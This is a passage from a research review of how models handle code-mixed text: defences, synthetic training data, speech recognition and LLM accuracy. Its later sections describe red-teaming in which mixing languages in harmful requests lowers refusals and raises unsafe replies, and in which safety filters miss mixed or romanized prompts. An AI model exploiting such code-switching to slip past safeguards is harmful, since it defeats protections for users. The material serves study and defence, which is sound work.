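The codes add between 3 and 21 points under attack, but in the table their effect on natural text ranges from a loss of one point to a gain of 1.72 points. This gain amounts to 13 of 776 test messages. For RoBERTa on sentiment, the codes improve robustness but lower accuracy on natural text.

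Mamta and colleagues attribute the difference to the test messages, which contain few unusual spellings. The attack respelled about half the words in a message. It also replaces groups of letters with similar-sounding ones, which often leaves the Soundex code unchanged, so the defence suits this attack unusually well. The defence would help much less against translation, since replacing "friend" with Hindi *dost*, for example, changes the code from F653 to D230.

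A variant that puts all the codes after the sentence did better on one natural dataset, raising BERT's accuracy at detecting aggression in Bengali–English comments from 70.75% to 75.89%. Some of those comments are in Bengali script, for which Soundex produces no codes, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. Mamta and colleagues didn't attack the models on this dataset.

Static adversarial examples again understated the difference in robustness between the models. On messages altered to fool an ordinary BERT, the control scored 57.54% on sentiment and the model with codes scored 63.01%, a difference of less than six points. Under a fresh attack, the difference was 21 points because the control fell to 41.16% while the score of the model with codes barely changed.

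The 33,014 sentences came partly from the datasets used for testing, and Mamta and colleagues don't say whether they removed the test messages. Both models may therefore do worse on entirely new messages than they did on the natural text in these tests. The control was trained on the same sentences, so the comparison in the table is still fair.

### Pretraining on synthetic and real mixtures

Birshert and Artemova protected their models by training them to predict hidden words in randomly mixed sentences. Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury (2021), in *BERTologiCoMix*, gave mBERT the same kind of training and tested the result on natural text. They compared three kinds of mixed sentences:

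- word swaps, which replace words in a sentence with their aligned translations, much as Birshert and Artemova did;
- grammatical mixes, which a program builds from parallel sentences under the equivalence constraint;
- real mixed sentences from Twitter and online forums.

Each version of mBERT was trained on 100,000 sentences of one kind, in either Spanish–English or Hindi–English. Santy and colleagues then fine-tuned it five times on each of eleven datasets from *GLUECoS*, using a different random seed each time. The table shows some of the average scores and, in the last row, the mean across all eleven datasets.

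| Test | Plain mBERT | Word swaps | Grammatical mixes | Real mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Spanish–English | 67.81 | 68.07 | 68.64 | 68.51 |
| Sentiment, Hindi–English | 58.42 | 58.08 | 57.90 | 58.25 |
| Names, Spanish–English | 59.50 | 59.39 | 59.88 | 60.46 |
| Question answering, Hindi–English | 71.95 | 70.53 | 70.11 | 73.54 |
| Inference, Hindi–English | 63.25 | 62.94 | 55.19 | 60.00 |
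| Mean of eleven tests | 75.68 | 75.72 | 75.03 | 75.76 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that real text improves performance the most and that synthetic text tends to lower it, but their figures hardly support this. Real text beats word swaps on only six of the eleven tests, and its mean is 0.05 points higher. Its clearest lead is in question answering, where scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 between runs. In natural language inference, extra training on any of the three kinds of mixed text gave lower scores than no extra training, though these scores varied even more.

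Later papers have nevertheless repeated the conclusion. *L3Cube-HingCorpus and HingBERT* (2022) cites the experiment as showing that real mixed data work "much better" than synthetic data. Kabir and colleagues cite it as a reason to be cautious about their own synthetic Bangla prompts. Their caution is sensible, but the experiment is better evidence that 100,000 sentences of any kind make little difference to mBERT.

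Santy and colleagues examined mBERT's attention heads, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. After training on any kind of mixed text, it was easier to tell from the heads' activity whether a sentence was mixed. So a model can become more sensitive to code-mixing without becoming noticeably better at tasks in mixed language.

Khanuja and colleagues had obtained better results with far more text. They trained mBERT on synthetic mixes that followed a linguistic theory, 2 million for Hindi–English and 8 million for Spanish–English, and then on 93,000 real mixed sentences for each pair. This modified mBERT beat the plain one on nine of the eleven datasets. The score for Spanish–English sentiment rose from 66.03 to 69.31, and the score for recognizing names in Hindi–English tweets rose from 74.96 to 78.21. The score for Hindi–English question answering fell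 from 71.96 to 68.01, but that test has only 63 questions. The mean gain over all eleven datasets was 0.9 points.

Khanuja and colleagues did not train a model on only synthetic or only real sentences, so the gain could come from either. Real sentences made up less than 5% of the total, but the model saw them last and for as many epochs as the synthetic ones. Santy and colleagues used about as many real sentences, without the synthetic ones, and gained almost nothing. This suggests that the millions of synthetic sentences helped, perhaps by preparing the model for the real ones, although the two experiments also differ in other training details.

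### When synthetic training examples help

CAT, by contrast, trains the model on the task itself with code-mixed examples. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis* (Zeng, 2024) tested this kind of training on text written by people. The main model was XLM-T, a version of XLM-R further pretrained on tweets. The test data were Spanish–English tweets and Malayalam–English YouTube comments, all labelled by people.

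Zeng made synthetic examples in two ways. The first used a program to translate random parts of labelled English tweets into Spanish, which is close to CAT's random mixing. In the second, Zeng gave GPT-4 between 15 and 50 of the natural examples and asked it to write new code-mixed messages with a given sentiment. The scores are weighted F1, in percent.

| Training data | Spanish–English | Malayalam–English |
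|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 58.8 | 84.3 |
| Random translation only | 49.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4 only | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Natural and random translation | 56.3 | not tested |
| Natural and GPT-4 | 60.3 | 76.3 |

Adding randomly translated tweets to the natural ones lowered the score by 2.5 points. A second table in the same paper gives the combined score as 49.1 instead of 56.3, so the loss may have been larger. With mBERT, however, adding them raised the score from 50.3 to 51.2.

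Factors other than random switch points may explain most of XLM-T's loss. The English tweets came from other collections, and the randomly translated messages averaged 23 words, compared with 13 for the natural ones. GPT-4 had seen examples of the natural tweets, so it could imitate their topics, length and style as well as their mixing. CAT mixes the task's own training data, which avoids a mismatch only if that data resembles what bilinguals write.

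Zeng proposes that synthetic examples help most when a model does poorly without them. Adding GPT-4's synthetic examples to 3,000 natural Spanish–English tweets raised XLM-T's score from 54.7 to 59.8, higher than the 58.8 it reached with all 12,194 natural tweets. In Malayalam–English, where the model scored 84.3 with natural data alone, adding GPT-4's examples lowered the score by eight points.

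The kind of mixing also mattered. The Malayalam–English comments mostly insert English words into Malayalam sentences, whereas GPT-4 tended to make English the dominant language. Bilingual judges still rated GPT-4's sentences about as natural as the real comments, so a mixed sentence can be natural without matching how a particular group of writers mixes languages. This is a problem for CAT, which always starts from English.

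### Evidence from translation and speech

In *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent*, Hamed, Vu and Habash (2025) made a broader comparison of synthetic data, covering translation and speech recognition. They mixed Egyptian Arabic and English in several ways, from dictionary replacement to a translation model that had learned from natural mixed sentences, and tested the results on natural mixed speech and its transcripts.

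In translation, more natural synthetic data gave better results. The share of synthetic sentences that human judges considered natural correlated with translation quality at 0.92 across only six mixing methods when training included no real mixed sentences, and at 0.97 across only eight when it did. Dictionary replacement, which can choose the wrong sense of a word, made translation worse than using no synthetic data. Replacing random words with their aligned translations, as CAT does with phrases, did not significantly improve translation once the training set included real mixed sentences. The two methods that still helped had both learned where to switch languages from real mixed text.

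In speech recognition, accuracy did not correlate significantly with the naturalness of the synthetic sentences. Random aligned replacement was among the best methods, lowering the word error rate (the share of words transcribed wrongly, left out or wrongly added) from 34.4% to 32.5%. The synthetic sentences were used only to train a language model that helps choose between candidate transcripts, and such a model may benefit from training on the right words even in odd combinations. Natural data helped far more, as about 3,300 recorded sentences from the same collection as the test had already cut the error rate from 64.5% to 34.4%.

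*Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* (Ugan and Waibel, 2026) tested whether synthetic code-mixed speech helps a model that is already strong. The model was Whisper, a multilingual speech recognizer, and the data were German–English sentences written by GPT-4o and read aloud by a speech synthesizer. Standard fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights. A Bayesian variant also pulled those weights towards zero, so it changed the original model less. The table gives error rates in percent, and the last column counts only the English words in mixed sentences.

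| Model | German | English | Mixed | English words in mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 8.53 | 13.56 | 11.49 | 26.59 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 13.00 | 33.19 | 20.02 | 43.47 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 9.29 | 13.59 | 10.88 | 20.84 |

Standard fine-tuning nearly doubled the error rate on mixed speech, even with all 246,503 synthetic recordings. With 1,000 recordings, the error rate was even higher, at 66.00%. The Bayesian variant gave a small improvement with the same recordings. Ugan and Waibel conclude that how researchers train a strong model on new data matters more than how they produce the data.

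Standard fine-tuning more than doubled the error rate on plain English, but this may be because the training speech was all artificial rather than because it was code-mixed. Fine-tuning on artificial voices reading plain German would show how much of the increase comes from the voices. The code-mixed test also consists of sentences read aloud. On conversational speech, the Bayesian variant performed similarly to the original model rather than better.

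These speech results are mainly a reason to test text classifiers for lost abilities after fine-tuning on synthetic mixes. Such tuning can damage what a strong model already does well, and this happens with text too, since IndoBERT's performance on plain Indonesian collapsed after tuning on mixed text alone. The error rates don't carry over to text classification, because a speech recognizer has to get every word right, while a sentiment classifier can misread several words and still choose the right label. Some recognition errors also come from sound alone, as when Whisper transcribed "matter" in a German sentence as *meta*. Text classifiers also avoid one likely cause of the damage, the artificial voice in synthetic speech.

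### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of one model on different versions of the same English examples, then test them all on natural text that mixes English with one other language. Einolghozati and colleagues' requests, which bilingual speakers wrote for the dataset, would suit this well. One example is *Dime el clima para next Friday* ("Tell me the weather for next Friday"). The test set contains 1,167 requests, and the model must identify the intent and every slot correctly.

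Einolghozati and colleagues have already run part of the experiment with XLM-R:

| Training data | Mixed requests fully correct |
|---|---|
| English | 66.6% |
| English and machine-translated Spanish | 69.2% |
| English, machine-translated Spanish and about 100 mixed requests | 84.1% |
| English and a separate set of Spanish requests | 91.2% |
| Mixed requests (4,077) | 94.4% |

The gap between 69.2% and 94.4% leaves plenty of room for mixing to improve accuracy. The high score with separate Spanish requests suggests that much of the difficulty is learning the task in Spanish. A model trained on Spanish requests alone scored 88.1%, far higher than the English one, probably because most of the verbs and function words in the mixed requests are Spanish.

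Four copies of XLM-R would need training:

1. on the English requests only;
2. on the English requests and their Spanish translations;
3. on the English requests and random mixes made from those translations;
4. on the English requests and mixes from the same translations that a search selects because they raise the current model's loss.

The last three copies should train for the same number of steps, and a second comparison should give the random and searched versions equal computing time. Each copy needs several runs with different seeds, and should be tested on plain English, on the natural mixed requests and against a fresh attack. With 1,167 requests, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test could detect a gain of several points but not gains as small as those in Mamta and colleagues' table.

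Slot labels must stay with the right words when a program replaces parts of a request, or the errors could spoil the result. When Einolghozati and colleagues used a cruder aligner to transfer labels to the translated requests, accuracy fell to 65.8%, below English-only training. Reporting intents separately would reveal this problem. The mixes should also come in two versions, one with English grammar and one with Spanish grammar, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that the training used the wrong matrix language.

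The possible explanations of CAT's success predict different results:

| If this is true | Accuracy on natural mixed requests | Accuracy under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn only the program's kind of substitution | Random and searched mixes no better than translations | Both better than translations |
| Any mixing teaches a model to combine the languages | Random and searched mixes about equal, both better than translations | Both better than translations |
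| Resistance to the worst case carries over to natural text | Searched mixes best, then random mixes, then translations | Searched mixes best |
| Searched mixes teach wrong labels or shortcuts | Searched mixes worse than translations | Searched mixes may still be best |

Every row is compatible with higher accuracy under attack (the last column), so only results on the natural requests can distinguish the explanations. Mamta and colleagues' results look most like the first row, with large gains against respelling and little change on real messages, but their attack did not switch languages.

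A good result in one language pair would need to be repeated in another. *CST5* (2022) describes more than 10,000 Hindi–English requests annotated by people, which would allow a test on a pair with less similar grammar. Any such experiment should also include a model trained on about 100 natural mixed requests. In Spanish–English, that many requests raised accuracy by 15 points over training on English and translated Spanish. Where bilingual speakers are available to write such requests, a code-mixing program is worth using only if it produces a more accurate model than their requests do.

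## Large language models and safety filters given mixed-language input

Most of the models described so far are encoders with fewer than 600 million parameters, fine-tuned for a single task. Large language models can be more than a hundred times bigger, they answer by generating text, and people write to them in whatever mix of languages they like. These models also lose accuracy on mixed-language input, usually by a few percentage points. None of the tests below included a search for the most damaging mix, so they don't show how far accuracy could fall in the worst case.

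### Nouns replaced by rule and words replaced at random

Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, tested eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on XNLI, Belebele (questions about a short passage) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mix Arabic, French, German or Chinese into the English tests. In one version, it replaced nouns with their counterparts from a translation wherever the equivalence constraint and the matrix language frame allowed. In the other, it replaced about 20% of the words at random. The table gives accuracy over all three tests, with the range across the four embedded languages.

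| Model | English | Nouns replaced | Random words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.54 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.43–0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.69 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.66 |

Replacing random words did slightly less harm than replacing nouns. Mohamed and colleagues had expected it to do more, because the result looks less like the models' training text. Averaged over eight models and four languages, accuracy fell from 0.605 to 0.549 with nouns and to 0.555 with random words. They conclude that foreign words disrupt the processing of English even when the grammar is sound. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of grammar, because nouns carry more of a question's meaning than a random selection that includes "the" and "of". Replacing the same number of nouns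 without regard to grammar would have been a better control.

The result reverses when English supplies the embedded words. Mistral 7B scored 0.35 on the tests in Arabic and 0.48 when the Arabic contained English nouns. It scored 0.57 in English and 0.47 when the English contained Arabic nouns. Both mixtures scored between pure Arabic and pure English, so whether mixing appears to help or hurt depends on the starting language. Models that already handled the matrix language well gained little. With embedded English, Llama 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.66 in Arabic and stayed at 0.67 in German.

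Claude mixed each question without querying the model under test, so these small losses don't show that large language models have overcome the weakness that Bumblebee exposed. A closer comparison is Tan and Joty's random mixing, which lowered XLM-R large's score by about 5 to 14 points, depending on the baseline, though their mixes drew on up to fourteen embedded languages. Researchers could run Bumblebee on open models, which return the probabilities its search needs.

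Extra languages made Bumblebee much stronger, but they help an attacker little without a search for the worst replacements. On MMLU, Qwen 72B's score fell from 0.77 in English to 0.74 when the nouns came from two languages, and to 0.73 when they came from four. Some smaller models did no worse with four than with two.

### What fine-tuning on mixed text recovers

Mohamed and colleagues first tried telling the models that the input would mix English with another language. Qwen 72B's scores rose to between 0.70 and 0.72, above its 0.69 on the English questions, which were given without this instruction. Llama 70B's score on English mixed with Chinese fell from 0.67 to 0.50. These changes are larger than most of the losses from mixing languages, so prompt wording is a serious confound in such tests.

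They then fine-tuned Llama 8B on about 14,600 examples made from transcripts of TED talks. In each example, the model had to combine an English passage and its translation into a mixed version, so it was trained to write mixed text, not to answer questions about it. Accuracy rose by 0.04 on English mixed with Arabic, from 0.48 to 0.52, and by 0.03 on English mixed with French. These gains recovered between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to mixing.

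The gain carried over from one task to another, which CAT's did not have to do. Otherwise the test resembled the training, since both replaced nouns by the same method, used English grammar, and embedded the same four languages. The experiment therefore can't show whether fine-tuning would help with randomly chosen words, English words in Arabic sentences, or text written by bilingual people. It also lacks a control model fine-tuned on the same talks and translations without mixing. A control of this kind accounted for much of CAT's gain.

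In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), fine-tuned open models did better than prompted models on Romanian sentences mixed with other languages. This held for every mixing method tested, including random replacement, which produced visibly poor sentences. Fine-tuned models evidently adapt to odd mixtures too, so a gain on synthetic text is weak evidence that they have learned anything about natural mixing. *A Two-Way Street* notes that most work on large language models measures the effect of mixed input, and that few studies directly test mixed training.

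### Naturalness and accuracy on factual questions

The 11% fall mentioned earlier comes from *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (January 2026), which introduced the CodeMixQA test. The test mixes 1,000 English questions about obscure facts with twelve other languages. Four of these, all Indian or Pakistani, appear both in their own script and in Latin letters, which makes sixteen variants. GPT-5.2 wrote four mixed versions of each question for each variant, and native speakers rated a sample on a scale of 1 to 5.

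| Version of the question | Average F1, eleven models | Naturalness | Accuracy of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 16.89 | | |
| Random switches | 14.51 | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Switches meant to sound natural | 14.58 | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| English grammar | 14.94 | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Other language's grammar | 14.42 | 3.88 | 4.45 |

The 11% fall is relative; in absolute terms, the average drops by 2.3 points. GPT-4.1, the best model tested, drops from 40.1 to 36.8. Faulty questions may explain some of this. The raters gave the versions mixed with Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, less than 3 out of 5 for meaning, and GPT-4.1 got its lowest score on those versions.

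CodeMixQA reports a trade-off in which models do best on the version that native speakers find least natural, the one with English grammar. The difference in naturalness is large, but the difference in F1 is only half a point and comes mainly from a few models. GPT-OSS 120B scored 24.1 with English grammar and 21.1 with the other language's grammar, while Llama 3.3 70B did better with the other language's grammar. Still, tests that always start from English, as Tan and Joty's do, could underestimate the difficulty of real text because they use the kind of mixing that bilingual people like least and that most of these models handle best.

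Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, gave questions from the same collection to ten open models, including some from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 series. They added a version of each question wholly in the other language; CodeMixQA has no such version.

| Question | Mean F1, ten models | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
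| English | 14.8 | 16.6 | 21.4 |
| English grammar, some foreign words | 11.3 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| Foreign grammar, some English words | 8.7 | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Wholly in the other language | 6.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |

On average, mixed questions are harder than English ones and easier than foreign ones, as they were for Mistral 7B. Much of the apparent difficulty with mixing may therefore be weakness in the foreign language. At least three Qwen models, including Qwen3.5-27B, are exceptions. They did worse on the mixture with foreign grammar than on either pure language. This pattern would suggest difficulty in combining languages, but their scores on the mixture are at most 1.4 points below their foreign-language scores.

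The scoring may also exaggerate the losses, because Park and colleagues count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. A correct Korean answer to a Korean question gets no credit when the reference is in English. *A Two-Way Street* reports that models often reply to mixed input in the wrong language.

Park and colleagues also compared the models' internal representation of each mixed question with those of its two pure versions. Mixed questions with English grammar were closer to the English version, and those with foreign grammar were closer to the foreign one. They then shifted the representations of the foreign words towards the average of the English words in the same question while the model processed it. This raised F1 in all the models without any training. It works by making the question more like English, in which these models can answer more questions, so it does not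 necessarily make them better at combining languages.

### Unsafe replies, refusals and misunderstandings

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training is in English. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) tested how well this training works when requests mix languages by giving models 315 harmful requests in English and in mixed language. GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained unsafe content, contained words of refusal, and showed that the model had understood the request. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each criterion, first for English requests and then for mixed-language ones.

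| Model | Unsafe | Refusal | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.65 → 26.03 | 99.18 → 54.18 | 89.05 → 67.22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27 → 3.18 | 98.96 → 67.03 | 95.43 → 80.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.28 → 33.63 | 96.51 → 45.08 | 97.18 → 78.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.13 → 43.17 | 96.88 → 53.85 | 91.08 → 70.18 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45 → 46.74 | 94.37 → 52.11 | 90.16 → 85.14 |

GPT-4o's scores show why refusals and unsafe replies need to be measured separately. In English, the two rates add up to almost 113%, so at least 12.8% of the replies refused and still contained unsafe content. In mixed language they add up to about 80%, so at least a fifth of the replies neither refused nor contained unsafe content. Many of those were probably misunderstandings, such as a translation of the request or a remark about its languages. Refusals fell by 45 points in mixed language, but unsafe replies rose by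 12, so counting only refusals would overstate the loss of safety.

A model can't do much harm with a request it doesn't understand, so a low rate of unsafe replies may reflect poor comprehension rather than good judgment. Qwen 1.5 understood the mixed requests best and also had the largest rise in unsafe replies. Fine-tuning on mixed text could make a model with poor comprehension less safe if it improves comprehension but not refusal. Claude 3 Sonnet understood most of the mixed requests and still rarely gave unsafe replies, but Yoo and colleagues suspect that its training had included the English originals of these requests.

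Mixing languages also reduced comprehension of ordinary requests. On 300 ordinary questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.94 in English to 83.20 in mixed language. The mixtures were extreme, averaging nearly eight languages per request. Requests that combined only two languages, as bilingual people do, also drew more unsafe replies than requests in one language, though fewer than the full mixture.

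Comparing mixed-language requests only with English ones again overstates the effect of mixing. When the requests were entirely in Javanese, a language with little training text, 21.02% of GPT-4o's replies were unsafe. The increase from English to Javanese was 60% of the increase from English to mixed input for GPT-4o, and nearly 80% for Qwen 1.5, so most of the increase appears without any mixing.

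*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October 2026, using 190 harmful requests in English and in eight versions that mixed English with Chinese, Spanish or both. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Model | English | Lowest and highest of the eight mixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0–1.1% |
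| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 3.7–10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7–11.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6–25.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every version, so multilingual training does not inevitably cause this weakness. Mistral Small 4's failure rate more than doubled in the worst version. Some of that increase is chance, because the highest of eight measured rates tends to overstate the true rate, but seven of the eight were at least 7 percentage points above the English rate. Chinese and Spanish both have plenty of training text, and a language with less might have given worse results.

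Zhou and colleagues also checked their language-model judges against two people who read 185 of the replies. The main judge agreed with the human verdict on refusal in 182 cases and on unsafe content in 178. It labelled 20 replies unsafe, while the human readers labelled 15 unsafe. In a pilot, replacing one judge with another raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's measured rate of unsafe replies from 6.4% to 17.4%, although the replies were the same. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and the fall from GPT-4o's 26% to GPT-5.4-mini's 1% is not a measure of progress.

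One study seems to show that mixed text makes models safer. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested twelve models in twelve South Asian languages with prompts that press the model to ignore its rules. The model had to reply in a fixed JSON format, stating whether it complied, refused or abstained. The prompts' success rate was 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in Latin letters and 0.488 in mixed text.

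"Mixed" here means that some lines of a prompt are in native script and others in Latin letters, all in one language, so the result does not directly apply to code-mixing. It is also poor evidence about harm, because the tasks in these prompts were harmless and a reply in the wrong format counted as abstaining. A model that garbled its reply because the text was romanized would therefore have looked safer. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri dropped the format requirement, success was above 0.93 for every model, which is unsurprising when the task is harmless and any answer without a refusal counts as success.

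### Whether harm-related words lose their influence

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* offers an explanation for the rise in unsafe replies. It covers three small open models and ten languages, with English as the embedded language. On requests not tied to any one culture, the share of unsafe replies rose from 9% in English to 68% in mixed language for phi-4B, from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B, and from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. These increases are much larger than those in the other two studies, perhaps partly because the mixed requests took their grammar from the other language and the researchers compared them only with English requests.

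To find the cause, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word of a request contributed to the reply. They ranked the words by this estimate and measured how far a word's importance fell between the two versions of a request:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{r_{\text{English}}} - \frac{1}{r_{\text{mixed}}}$$

Here $r$ is the word's rank, where 1 is the most influential. A word that drops from first to fourth place has $\Delta = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. A word that drops from tenth to fortieth has only 0.075, so the measure mostly reflects changes among the top few words.

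When a model replied safely in English but unsafely in mixed language, the words whose scores fell most were often those that signalled harm. In one example, the score of a word for damage fell from 0.92 to 0.33. When both replies were safe, or both unsafe, the words' ranks changed little. The researchers infer that mixing languages weakens the signals that normally make the model refuse.

The evidence fits that account, but the causation could also be reversed. Integrated gradients measures how much each word influenced the reply the model gave. A refusal depends on the words that make a request harmful, while a compliant reply depends more on the request's details. The harm-related words could therefore lose influence because the model complied, whatever made it comply.

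In a further experiment, the researchers kept the requests to Mistral 7B in English and translated only the most toxic words. If these words matter because translation hides them, this should have produced many unsafe replies. With Bengali, however, translating two words gave an unsafe reply rate of 18%, close to the 20% for plain English and far below the 64% for fully mixed requests. Translating milder words had more effect, with an average rate of about 65% across languages, compared with 72% for full mixing. The researchers conclude that the context around a harmful word matters more than the word itself. That is plausible. If so, the harmful words' loss of influence is at most part of the cause, and a defence that checks only for such words looks inadequate.

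### Filters that screen the prompts

Many services put a separate safety filter in front of the language model, and these filters also have trouble with mixed text. Kabir and colleagues found that two such filters miss about twice as many unsafe Bangla prompts when the text is written in Latin letters.

*Going PLACES* (2026) is unusual in using prompts that people wrote in mixed language themselves, during challenges to find faults in image generators. For 2.13% of the prompts, a filter passed the mixed original but flagged an English translation. That percentage is of all prompts, including those that the filter would have passed in either form, so the share of unsafe prompts that slipped through because of mixing must be higher. Since the participants were testing image generators, the figure also doesn't show what someone could achieve by trying different mixtures on the filter.

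Models vary greatly in how often they wrongly flag harmless mixed-language posts. In the Tamil–English test by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues, mixing changed 60.8% of the decisions based on MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech detection model, compared with 26.5% for mBERT. MetaHateBERT also flagged many more harmless posts. With HateBERT, another hate-speech model, nearly every mixed post went to a human reviewer. A service could avoid many of these problems by testing several models on mixed text before choosing one.

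Training on foreign text can cause the same kind of error. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter whose developers, in an early design, translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Adilazuarda and colleagues' models trained only on mixed reviews may have learned a similar shortcut. HaloGuard's developers fixed the problem by including both harmful and harmless examples in every language. A filter trained on code-mixed adversarial examples needs the same balance, and a test on harmless mixed messages to check that it worked.
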